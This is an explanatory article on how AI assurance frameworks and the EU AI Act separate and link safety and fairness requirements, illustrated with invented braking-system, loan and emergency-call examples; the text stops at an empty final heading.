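# Safety and Fairness Requirements in AI Assurance Frameworks

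## What do safety requirements and fairness requirements each ask for?

AI assurance uses evidence and argument to give people justified confidence that an AI system meets stated requirements. Those who need that confidence, such as a hospital buying a diagnostic tool or a regulator deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, usually didn't build the system. Many of them rely on an assurance framework, a published set of requirements, questions or steps for assessing whether a system deserves trust. Most frameworks require, under separate headings, that the system be robust and safe and that it not discriminate. Engineers in fields such as transport and medicine developed the reasoning behind the safety requirement, while the fairness requirement grew out of discrimination law and, more recently, statistics.

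### What assurance consists of

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against benchmarks or rules, and communicating them to the people who have to decide. Developers and the firms that deploy their systems can do this themselves, but outside specialists now sell it as a service. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies worked in the British assurance market in 2024, and the market was worth about £1.01 billion. The roadmap also says that technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what standards systems and their assessors have to meet. Regulators are not the only source of demand. The trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next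 Step* that investors want assurance evidence as part of due diligence and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover.

Forms of assurance differ mainly in what the assessor examines. With a checklist, a team answers questions about its own system. ALTAI, which the European Commission's expert group published in 2020, is one example. A checklist costs little and catches things people forget, but its reliability depends on how candidly the team answers. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, covers who in the organisation is responsible for risks, what controls exist, and how managers review them. A company can have an exemplary process and still release a poor model. In a conformity assessment, the assessor checks, often with performance tests, whether the product itself meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market. This works only if the requirements are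 precise enough to test.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. Its author starts from a top claim ("this braking system is acceptably safe in city traffic"), breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Later findings can overturn this evidence. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) value the method because outsiders can review and contest the argument, and they want developers to use it for fairness as well as safety.

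### How engineers reason about safety

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC for people who draft standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Something safe can therefore still carry some risk, but the guide warns that the public tends to hear "safe" as "protected from all hazards". It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Whether AI safety should also cover discrimination is disputed.

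Suppose a car's camera detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking. The assessor first identifies who will use the car, who else it will affect, and how people will foreseeably misuse it. The assessor then lists the hazards, including the detector missing somebody crossing at dusk.

The next step is to estimate the risk. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. With invented numbers, suppose the car meets a crossing pedestrian at dusk 200 times a year, the detector misses one in 1,000, and after one miss in 20 neither the driver nor the pedestrian reacts in time. The car then hits someone 200 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would hit 1,000 people a year.

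If the risk is too high, the manufacturer has to reduce it, and the guide sets the order of measures. The first is inherently safe design. For example, the car could drive more slowly where many people cross. The second is guards and protective devices, such as a radar that can trigger the brakes independently of the camera. The last is information for users, such as a warning in the manual. Design comes first because a design feature is likely to keep working, whereas guards sometimes fail and people ignore instructions. The designer also has to check that a measure does not create a new intolerable risk. If a detector makes the car brake hard for shadows, for example, the car behind may run into it.

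The assessor then compares the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these steps, with the tolerable level, and repeats the process if it is still too high. Setting the tolerable level is the least mathematical part of the procedure. ISO/IEC base it on society's current values and on a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, with cost as one factor, and they want it reviewed as technology improves. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, adds that one has to ask to whom a risk is acceptable, and in light of what other considerations. For example, a pedestrian bears part of the risk of a driverless taxi without getting the benefit of the ride.

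Safety engineers also consider differences between people. According to the guide, they should consider vulnerable consumers. Its definition covers consumers at greater risk because of their age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or inability to access safety information, but does not list race or sex.

Machine learning makes an early step of the procedure, listing the hazards, more difficult. Habli thinks hazard analysis is challenging but feasible for a system with one narrow purpose. It is much harder for a general-purpose model with no fixed context of use, and the firms that deploy such models often can't estimate how likely harm is because they lack the necessary access to the model and its training data.

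### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and security

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a text from the US standards agency NIST that is now under revision, distinguishes safety from accuracy and reliability, which people often confuse with it. Accuracy is how close a system's results are to the truth, such as how many of the pedestrians in a test set a car's detector finds. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For the detector, this could mean still finding pedestrians after five years on the road.

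Technical robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as intended despite errors, attacks, or changed conditions such as fog or a dirty lens. NIST uses "robustness" more narrowly, to mean maintaining performance under varied circumstances, and covers deliberate attack mainly under security and resilience. Habli distinguishes safety from security by intent, classing unintended harm as a safety accident or incident and malicious harm as a security event.

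Properties such as accuracy and robustness can belong to a single component, but safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. A car with an accurate and robust detector is still unsafe if its brakes are worn out, while a mediocre detector may be good enough for a delivery robot that moves at walking pace.

### Discrimination in law

Fairness is the absence of unjustified disadvantage to people or groups. Its legal core is non-discrimination. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* illustrates the two main forms of discrimination and protects nine characteristics: race, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. These partly overlap with the safety engineers' list of vulnerable people, most obviously on age and disability.

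Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A lender that rejects women because they are women discriminates directly. It cannot defend this with a good commercial reason, because the Act's definition of direct discrimination allows justification only for age.

Indirect discrimination has four parts: someone applies a provision, criterion or practice to everybody alike; it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage; it puts the claimant at that disadvantage; and whoever applies it cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It does not require treating anybody less favourably because of the characteristic. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute in London, gives the example of a job advertisement that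 asks for native English speakers, which excludes fluent applicants of other nationalities. It also describes a hospital model that used an apparently neutral measure, the past cost of patients' care, to score their need for extra care. Patients from racial minorities had faced barriers to getting care, so less had been spent on them, and the model scored them as less needy than equally ill patients from the majority.

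The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) made the same distinction for racial and ethnic origin. American lawyers speak of disparate treatment and disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, took the position that the main federal law on credit discrimination does not authorise disparate-impact claims, as the law firm Husch Blackwell reported in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, thought it unclear whether the courts would agree, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). For now, a loan model with an unintended skew raises a different legal question in London than under US federal credit rules.

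### Measuring fairness

People have to identify a disadvantage and measure its size before they can argue over whether it is justified, and statisticians have several measures for this. For a loan model, let $A$ be the applicant's group, $Y$ the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), $\hat{Y}$ the decision (1 if the model approves the loan) and $S$ the model's estimate of the probability of repayment.

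Equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity, require

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

A loan model satisfies this when it approves the same share of applicants from each group, whether or not they would repay.

Equal error rates, or equalised odds, require

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

This requirement applies only partly to a pedestrian detector. The detector should miss the same share of children as of adults, but its false alarms can't be assigned to either group because they occur when nobody is there.

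Calibration requires

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b) = s$$

Among loan applicants whom the model scores at 80%, about 80% should turn out to repay, in every group.

The group error gap is the difference between two groups in how often the system makes a given error, in percentage points. A detector that misses 4% of adults and 9% of children has a gap of five points. The gap is unreliable when a group is small. If a test set contains forty wheelchair users, one extra miss raises their error rate by two and a half points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard audits often flag "violations" in small groups that are essentially noise, while rigid thresholds miss real disparities in larger groups. Ferrara proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which at least shows when there are too few data to draw a conclusion.

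When base rates differ, meaning the outcome is more common in one group than in another, the three measures generally cannot all hold at once. In an invented example, 80 of every 100 applicants in the first group would repay a loan, compared with 50 of every 100 in the second. The model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, so the error rates are equal. But it approves 76 people in the first group and 55 in the second, so the selection rates differ. The share of approved applicants who would repay also differs, at 95% (72 of 76) in the first group and 82% (45 of 55) in the second. Perfect prediction would equalise both the error rates and the repayment shares, but the model would still approve 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second.

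Disagreement over how to measure fairness has caused trouble in practice, as with COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. As Kaas and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory because Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were more likely than their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. Others replied that the tool was fair because a given score corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race. The two sides were using different measures of fairness, error rates and calibration, and calculation alone could not settle which mattered more.

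*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) reviewed European case law and found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, which statistics to admit and how large a disparity is too large. The paper favours a standard statistic as baseline evidence but leaves its interpretation to the judge. On this view, a difference in error rates between groups can support a claim of discrimination but does not prove it on its own.

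### A limit and a comparison

The simplest safety requirement limits risk, $R \le T$, where $R$ is the residual risk and $T$ is the tolerable level. The measurable part of the simplest fairness requirement limits the difference between two groups' error rates, $|e_a - e_b| \le d$, where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the error rates and $d$ is the largest difference accepted without justification. A system can therefore meet the safety requirement even if the risk falls very unevenly, and meet the fairness requirement even if both groups' error rates are high.

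A system can therefore pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the tolerable level for an automatic braking system is ten collisions per million crossings, and the system causes two per million among people on foot and six per million among people in wheelchairs. Both rates are within the limit, but wheelchair users face three times the risk. A different system that misses one in five pedestrians after dark, whoever they are, has a group error gap of zero but is too dangerous for public roads.

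## How do voluntary frameworks arrange the two?

Most voluntary frameworks connect their safety and fairness headings only through a general procedure, such as a shared risk process or a step for settling conflicts between requirements. A finding that wheelchair users face a threefold risk of collision fits under either heading, so the safety team and the fairness team can each leave it to the other. Whether anybody acts on the finding therefore depends partly on where the assessor records it.

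### The EU's four principles

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 independent members from universities, industry and civil society. The group's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part is based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision.

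Prevention of harm covers people's physical and mental integrity, and the group wanted vulnerable people to get more attention under this principle. Fairness covers a just distribution of benefits and burdens, freedom from unfair bias, and people's ability to contest decisions. The wheelchair users' extra collisions come under both principles, since they injure vulnerable people and are an unevenly shared burden.

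The group then derived seven requirements from the principles: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. It tied the safety and privacy requirements to the principle of prevention of harm, and the non-discrimination requirement to the principle of fairness. It invoked both principles together only for societal and environmental well-being, which covers the environment, work and democracy.

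### The questions in ALTAI

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, turns the seven requirements into questions that teams answer about their own systems. The group had piloted an earlier version in 2019 and held fifty interviews with companies. It recommends that designers, data scientists, lawyers, procurement staff and managers answer the questions together. The group does not guarantee that a system meets the requirements once a team has worked through the list.

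Requirement 2, on technical robustness and safety, has four parts. The security questions concern attacks, such as tampering with the training data, and whether the team has tried to break into its own system. The general safety questions follow the engineers' procedure fairly closely. The team defines risks and risk levels for each use, considers misuse, and plans a backup such as a duplicate system. One of the general safety questions is "Did you put in place a process to continuously measure and assess risks?"

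On accuracy, the group asks whether errors could have critical consequences and whether the data are "representative of the environment the system will be deployed in". In a footnote, it warns that overall accuracy may be the wrong measure and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives. The reliability questions cover tested fallback plans and the handling of low-confidence results. For systems that keep learning in use, they also cover the chance that the system finds odd ways to score well on its objective.

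None of the questions under requirement 2 are about differences between groups of people, and a team could answer all of them with averages. The question about representative data comes closest, because the environment a car drives in includes the people in the street.

Requirement 5, on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, has three parts. In the part on unfair bias, the group wants teams to test for specific groups, monitor bias throughout the system's life and measure fairness by a definition they have chosen. The group asks teams, "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" and whether they consulted the communities affected. The part on accessibility deals mostly with interfaces, for instance whether they work with a screen reader, but it also includes a question about whether some groups "might be disproportionately affected by the outcomes of the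 AI system". The last part, on stakeholder participation, has a single question about involving as many kinds of people as possible in design and development.

A few parts of ALTAI connect safety and fairness. The glossary terms for requirement 2 include "AI bias", which the group defines as "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes". This definition makes bias a type of error, so a question about it would fit naturally under accuracy, but that section has none. Under requirement 5, the group wants a channel for flagging bias, discrimination or poor performance. The group also recommends a fundamental rights impact assessment before a team starts on ALTAI. The sample questions for that assessment cover discrimination and, separately, whether the team tests and monitors for harm to children, who are both a protected age group and at physical risk.

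Requirement 7, on accountability, links safety and fairness most closely. Suppliers, users and workers should be able to report "potential vulnerabilities, risks or biases", and the group asks whether these reports lead the team to revise its risk management. A report of bias could therefore reach the people responsible for safety. The group also expects teams to identify conflicts between requirements, weigh them by the risk they pose to safety and ethical principles, and document the decision.

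This trade-off step works for conflicts, such as when a change makes a detector fairer but less accurate. It doesn't help with the wheelchair users. Their higher collision rate counts against the system on both safety and fairness, so there is no conflict to trigger the step.

### ALTAI applied to an emergency-braking system

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applies ALTAI to SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that brakes for pedestrians. When its radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network and brakes if the network detects a pedestrian. A "safety cage" compares the image with the network's training data. If the image differs too much from that data, SMIRK discards the network's output and prompts the driver to take over.

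The study is a paper exercise in which its eight authors invented a supplier, Company X, which develops SMIRK for a large carmaker, and answered ALTAI on its behalf. Two of them drafted the answers from ALTAI and SMIRK's documentation, two more revised the draft with ethics in mind, and the remaining four checked it from an industrial perspective. The team imagined four versions of the product, ranging from a minimal one for straight roads, perfect conditions and a single pedestrian to one that retrains itself every night in each car. They did not measure SMIRK's errors for any group, so the study is evidence of how a careful team fills in ALTAI but not of how well the prototype detects different people.

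For requirement 2, Company X would rely mainly on existing standards. It would obtain certification under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, in which risk combines severity, exposure and the driver's ability to control the situation. It would also apply ISO 21448, because ISO 26262 does not suit machine learning. For example, reviewing code reveals little about a network that learned its behaviour from data. Outside specialists would test the system, and every newly trained model would have to pass through automated statistical tests. Company X would also keep measuring the balance between false alarms and missed pedestrians.

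At a hazard workshop, the team ranked false alarms as more serious than missed pedestrians. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but sudden braking for no reason may cause a rear-end collision.

For requirement 5, Company X would plan its data collection around a broad demographic profile, based on an average cross-section of the EU population. It would check the user groups in its data against a list in UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. It would also test the model for bias with IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, train its staff in fairness, and consult groups representing elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children. Borg and colleagues modelled their definition of fairness on the definition of safety as the absence of unacceptable risk. They define fairness as the absence of unwanted bias that systematically favours privileged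 groups over unprivileged ones.

So the study took both its list of groups and the form of its definition from safety engineering, while its safety work took nothing from fairness. It treated missed pedestrians as a safety matter and unfair bias as a fairness matter, and did not discuss whether SMIRK might miss some people more often than others. The bias test could well reveal such a difference, but no answer in the study mentions using the result in the hazard analysis, where it might change the ranking of hazards.

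Part of the explanation is how ALTAI arranges its questions. Borg and colleagues excluded the whole accessibility part of requirement 5 because SMIRK doesn't communicate with drivers and the carmaker designs the interface. That is reasonable for questions about screen readers, but the question about disproportionately affected groups is in the same part, so they excluded it too. For SMIRK, that question is effectively whether the car is more likely to hit some pedestrians than others.

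The safety and fairness answers could also have been connected in two other parts of the design, the safety cage and the sampling plan. If the training data contain few wheelchair users, the cage is more likely to treat an image of one as unusual, and the car then leaves the braking to the driver. The cage is presented purely as a safety mechanism, but it would then protect some pedestrians less than others. The sampling plan matters because a test set that is representative of the population can still contain too few wheelchair users to show how often the detector misses them.

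The paper finds ALTAI largely applicable but criticizes its structure. It says requirement 2 covers so much that the list is unbalanced, and proposes splitting it into "Accuracy and Robustness" and "Safety and Security". It also says requirement 7 largely repeats requirements 2 and 4, and proposes moving several of its questions on risk management into requirement 2. On fairness, it objects that ALTAI requires a team to define the term without proposing any definitions to choose from. The glossary entry mentions only "a variety of ideas" such as equity, impartiality and justice, and an ideal of equal treatment, which is too vague for an engineer to test a pedestrian detector against.

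Their objection to redundancy counts somewhat against joining the two requirements more closely. Asking about group differences under both headings would make a long list longer, and the team might copy its answer from one place to the other. But one of the questions they wanted to move is about reporting vulnerabilities, risks and biases. Moving it to requirement 2 would put reports of bias directly in front of the safety team, so reorganizing the list could also help connect its parts.

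### ALTAI's current status

The expert group did not revise the list after publishing it. According to the European Commission, the group's mandate ended in July 2020, the month the list appeared. The Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page offers the list for download and links to a web version. ALTAI remains a voluntary self-assessment tool, separate from the binding rules of the EU's AI Act.

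*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) builds on ALTAI and presents a training course with 119 practical measures, sorted by ALTAI requirement and drawn from six use cases in an EU research project. Twenty-two measures are under technical robustness and safety, and thirteen are under diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The safety requirement now has two parts, as Borg and colleagues had wanted, though one covers robustness and reliability and the other covers human safety.

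The list shows how hard it is to separate safety from fairness. One fairness measure is to audit data for underrepresented cases, such as edge scenarios and "rare hazards". A safety engineer would consider this ordinary hazard analysis. The safety measures include identifying vulnerable users, giving them extra protection, and checking content moderators for bias. The accompanying checklist puts false positives and false negatives under safety, hallucinations by generative models under fairness, and risks to human safety partly under societal well-being.

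Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge that the requirements overlap and treat sorting problems among them as a matter of judgement. In eleven pilot training sessions, they saw participants assign the same problem to different requirements, and an issue first placed under non-discrimination might end up under oversight. Participants with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and non-discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness and safety. These observations are informal, but they suggest that the separate headings match a division between professions. If a company gives each requirement to the people who know it best, a problem that involves both safety and fairness may not get a full analysis from anyone.

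### Frameworks from other countries and bodies

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is the main American counterpart. The agency developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and released it for voluntary use in January 2023. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "safe" and "fair, with harmful bias managed".

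The NIST AI Risk Management Framework covers safety and fairness in separate items of its Measure function. Under Measure 2.6, a developer shows that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that it can fail safely. Under Measure 2.11, the developer evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The framework defines safety narrowly, as not endangering life, health, property or the environment, so discrimination is not in itself a safety problem. But its concept of harm is wider, and its examples of harm to people include both threats to physical safety and discrimination against a group. An organisation can therefore enter both in the same risk register and rank them together.

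The framework may also link safety and fairness through a third characteristic, "valid and reliable", on which the others depend. NIST notes there that accuracy measurements may include separate results for different segments of the data. A developer who separates a pedestrian detector's results this way gets the error rates that both the safety and fairness assessments need.

The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published an AI assessment catalogue in 2021, with an English edition in 2023. The catalogue is guidance for developers and assessors and has no legal force. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the assessor first decides whether the need for protection is low, medium or high. If it is medium or high, the developer sets criteria, documents the measures taken and argues that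 the remaining risk is acceptable. Reliability, which covers the performance and robustness of the AI component, is separate from safety, which covers what happens to people and property if the component fails. After the work on each dimension is done, the assessor considers them all together, including conflicts between them. By then it may be too late to collect more data on a small group.

In June 2024, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for the assurance of AI in government. It applies the country's eight voluntary AI ethics principles, which date from 2019, to the public sector. "Fairness" and "reliability and safety" are separate principles. Agencies have to consider data quality under both, and they use a common risk-based approach to decide how much assurance a system needs. As in ALTAI, fairness includes accessibility as well as freedom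 from unfair discrimination.

The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles, including "safety, security and robustness" and "fairness", which extends to unfair market outcomes. The government did not put the principles into law and left existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. Different public bodies can therefore end up handling safety and fairness. For instance, the regulator for medical devices deals with patient safety, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act. The white paper encouraged regulators to coordinate, including through joint guidance, but contained no common assessment of both principles for a particular product.

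Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in December 2023. An annex lists fairness, robustness, safety and security as optional objectives. An organisation applies the same cycle of risk assessment, treatment and review to whichever objectives it chooses. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The standard sets no limit on risk or on differences between groups.

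ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on carrying out the impact assessment. The organisation describes the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse, identifies the people it affects, and records the likely benefits and harms, considering safety and fairness among other subjects. Because the assessor starts from the people affected, this is probably the arrangement that makes the wheelchair users' problem easiest to record in full. If someone thinks to list them as a separate group, their entry can include both the extra collisions and the unequal treatment.

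| Framework | Where safety sits | Where fairness sits | What links them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Requirement 2, technical robustness and safety | Requirement 5, diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Trade-off step and reporting channel under requirement 7; a glossary reference to bias under requirement 2 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | "Safe"; Measure 2.6 | "Fair, with harmful bias managed"; Measure 2.11 | Shared risk process; optional breakdown of accuracy results |
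| Fraunhofer catalogue | Safety and security, with reliability separate | Fairness | Final assessment across all dimensions |
| Australian national framework | Reliability and safety | Fairness | Shared risk-based approach |
| UK principles | Safety, security and robustness | Fairness | No common step; coordination between regulators |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Optional objective in an annex | Optional objective in the same annex | Shared risk process and impact assessment |
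| ISO/IEC 42005 | One subject of the impact assessment | Another subject of the same assessment | A single record of benefits and harms |

A shared risk process links safety and fairness more usefully than a trade-off step, because it applies even when the two don't conflict. But it only works if the risk register is detailed enough. An entry such as "detector misses pedestrian", with one probability for everybody, hides the difference between groups. Separate entries for people on foot and people in wheelchairs would show the difference and force a decision about it. None of these frameworks makes this level of detail a general requirement for physical risks.

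### The revision of the NIST framework

The American framework's treatment of fairness is the least settled. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. According to the agency's website, the revised version was still in progress in August 2026. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, lists the framework as voluntary and non-binding.

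The instruction does not mention bias or discrimination, so its effect on the fairness characteristic depends on how broadly the agency reads it. The clearest target is an item under the govern function that prioritises diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies' risk programmes, reported in March 2026 that Measure 2.11 remained in the framework and still mattered, since financial regulators still cared about discriminatory outcomes. It advised firms not to wait for the final revision, because the framework's core structure was stable.

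The safety provisions would still offer some protection without Measure 2.11 if a system can injure people. A developer could discover the wheelchair users' higher risk by breaking down the accuracy results, and treat it as a residual risk under Measure 2.6. But the breakdown is optional, and Measure 2.6 concerns the risk of the system as a whole. A developer who used only averages could follow both the accuracy guidance and Measure 2.6 without discovering the higher risk.

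## What does EU law require of the two together?

The *EU AI Act* (2024) is binding, unlike the frameworks described so far. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems to look for safety risks and discrimination risks in a single process, and to check their data for biases that could cause either. But it sets no numerical limit on either kind of risk, and these duties do not apply yet.

Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several relevant provisions and postponed the main ones.

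### Which systems the duties cover

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law already requires an outside body to assess that product. Many medical devices qualify. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit, education and welfare.

The product route depends on physical safety. Under the Omnibus, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Components that only add convenience or efficiency do not count. A product feature that works badly for one ethnic group but cannot injure anybody is therefore not high-risk by this route. Annex III mostly covers systems that affect people's rights and opportunities, but it also includes systems whose errors can kill, such as those that rank emergency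 calls by urgency.

Emergency calls are a better example here than the pedestrian detector because cars belong to a group of products, listed in Section B of Annex I, for which sectoral rules apply in place of Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. The Commission now has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must go in an annex of health and safety requirements, so it is unclear how much of the AI Act's protection against discrimination will carry over.

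Suppose an ambulance service uses a system that ranks calls and underestimates the urgency of those from people who speak the national language poorly. The duties for this system and the rest of Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products apply from 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the duties to these dates because the supporting standards and the national authorities were late.

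If a type and model of system was already on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A public ambulance service could therefore use a system it bought in 2026 for four years before these duties apply to it.

### One risk process

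Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management process that runs throughout a system's life. The Act defines risk as safety engineers do, and the steps in the process are close to those they already use. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks, estimates them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adds what it learns once the system is on the market. It then reduces the risks in the engineers' usual order, starting with design.

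The main difference is that providers have to consider risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Fundamental rights in the EU include non-discrimination, so harm under Article 9 includes discrimination. The ambulance service's supplier has to deal with both the missed heart attacks and the unequal treatment of callers, and it can't leave either out on the grounds that another team handles it.

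Article 9 requires less detail. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but the article does not specify how much risk is acceptable or to whom. It also does not expressly require a separate estimate for each group. A provider could enter "system underestimates an emergency" as one hazard, with one probability for all callers. However, providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which should prompt some of them to split the entry by group.

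Providers also have to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. This prevents them from choosing a lenient threshold after seeing the results, though they may still choose one before.

Article 9 also requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact. For instance, the supplier might make the system more cautious with callers whose speech it processes less reliably. More of them would get an ambulance quickly, but crews might also attend more minor cases and reach other patients later. The supplier would have to balance these effects.

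### Bias in the data

Article 10 contains the clearest link between safety and fairness in the Act. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

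The three effects are alternatives, so a provider has to act on a bias that endangers people even if it is not unlawful discrimination. Discrimination law does not protect every group that a model may serve badly. Callers with a strong rural dialect, for example, may not share any protected characteristic, but if the system understands them poorly and sends ambulances late, the bias still affects their health.

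The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where applicable, they must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies these rules on grounds of both safety and fairness: good data help a system perform "as intended and safely" and keep it from becoming a source of discrimination. ALTAI, by contrast, put the question about representative data under safety and the questions about bias under fairness.

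Article 10 deals with data, but not every group difference comes from data. The supplier might train on a well-balanced set of recordings and then choose the cut-off for an urgent call based only on average performance. That cut-off could work less well for some groups, and the supplier would have to find the problem through the risk process in Article 9.

### Accuracy, robustness and feedback loops

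Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup systems, and protect it against attacks such as tampering with the training data. Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's law on digital products counts as meeting those of Article 15.

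Most of this concerns the system's performance as a whole, and Article 15 does not require separate accuracy figures for different groups. Article 13, on information for deployers, requires them only "when appropriate". A provider who considers them inappropriate could give the ambulance service a single figure for all callers.

Article 15 mentions bias once, in a rule for systems that keep learning after release. The provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. In an invented example, an emergency call system receives 1,000 calls about chest pain from fluent speakers and 1,000 from people who speak the language poorly, and 100 calls in each group are heart attacks. The system sends an ambulance immediately to 90 of the first group's heart attacks and 70 of the second's. If only those ambulance crews record diagnoses,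 the new data show heart attacks in 9% of the first group's calls and 7% of the second's, although the true rate is 10% in both. A model retrained on these records may give even lower priority to the second group's chest pain. This feedback loop makes the system less accurate and less fair, and it comes under robustness because it degrades the system over time.

### Sensitive data for bias tests

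Checking whether the system misses more emergencies in one ethnic group requires knowing which callers belong to that group. EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. Its "special categories" of personal data include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not age or sex. Comparing errors between children and adults is therefore legally easier than comparing them between ethnic groups or between people with and without a disability.

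The original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these additional organisations, Article 4a explicitly covers biases likely to affect health and safety, but it does not require them to test for bias.

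EU bodies disagreed about how strictly to limit the permission. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies advised keeping the stricter condition of "strict necessity", as the National Law Review reported. The legislators restored that condition, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

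An organisation must therefore show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias. It has to protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control who sees them, and record why it needed them. It may not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

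These conditions protect callers' privacy but make assurance harder. An outside auditor may be unable to recalculate the error rates from the original records, and a supplier that has deleted the data may struggle to repeat the test after an update. Legislators put the permission in Article 4a, in a chapter that already applies, so that providers could look for bias before Article 10 takes effect.

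### Who checks the result

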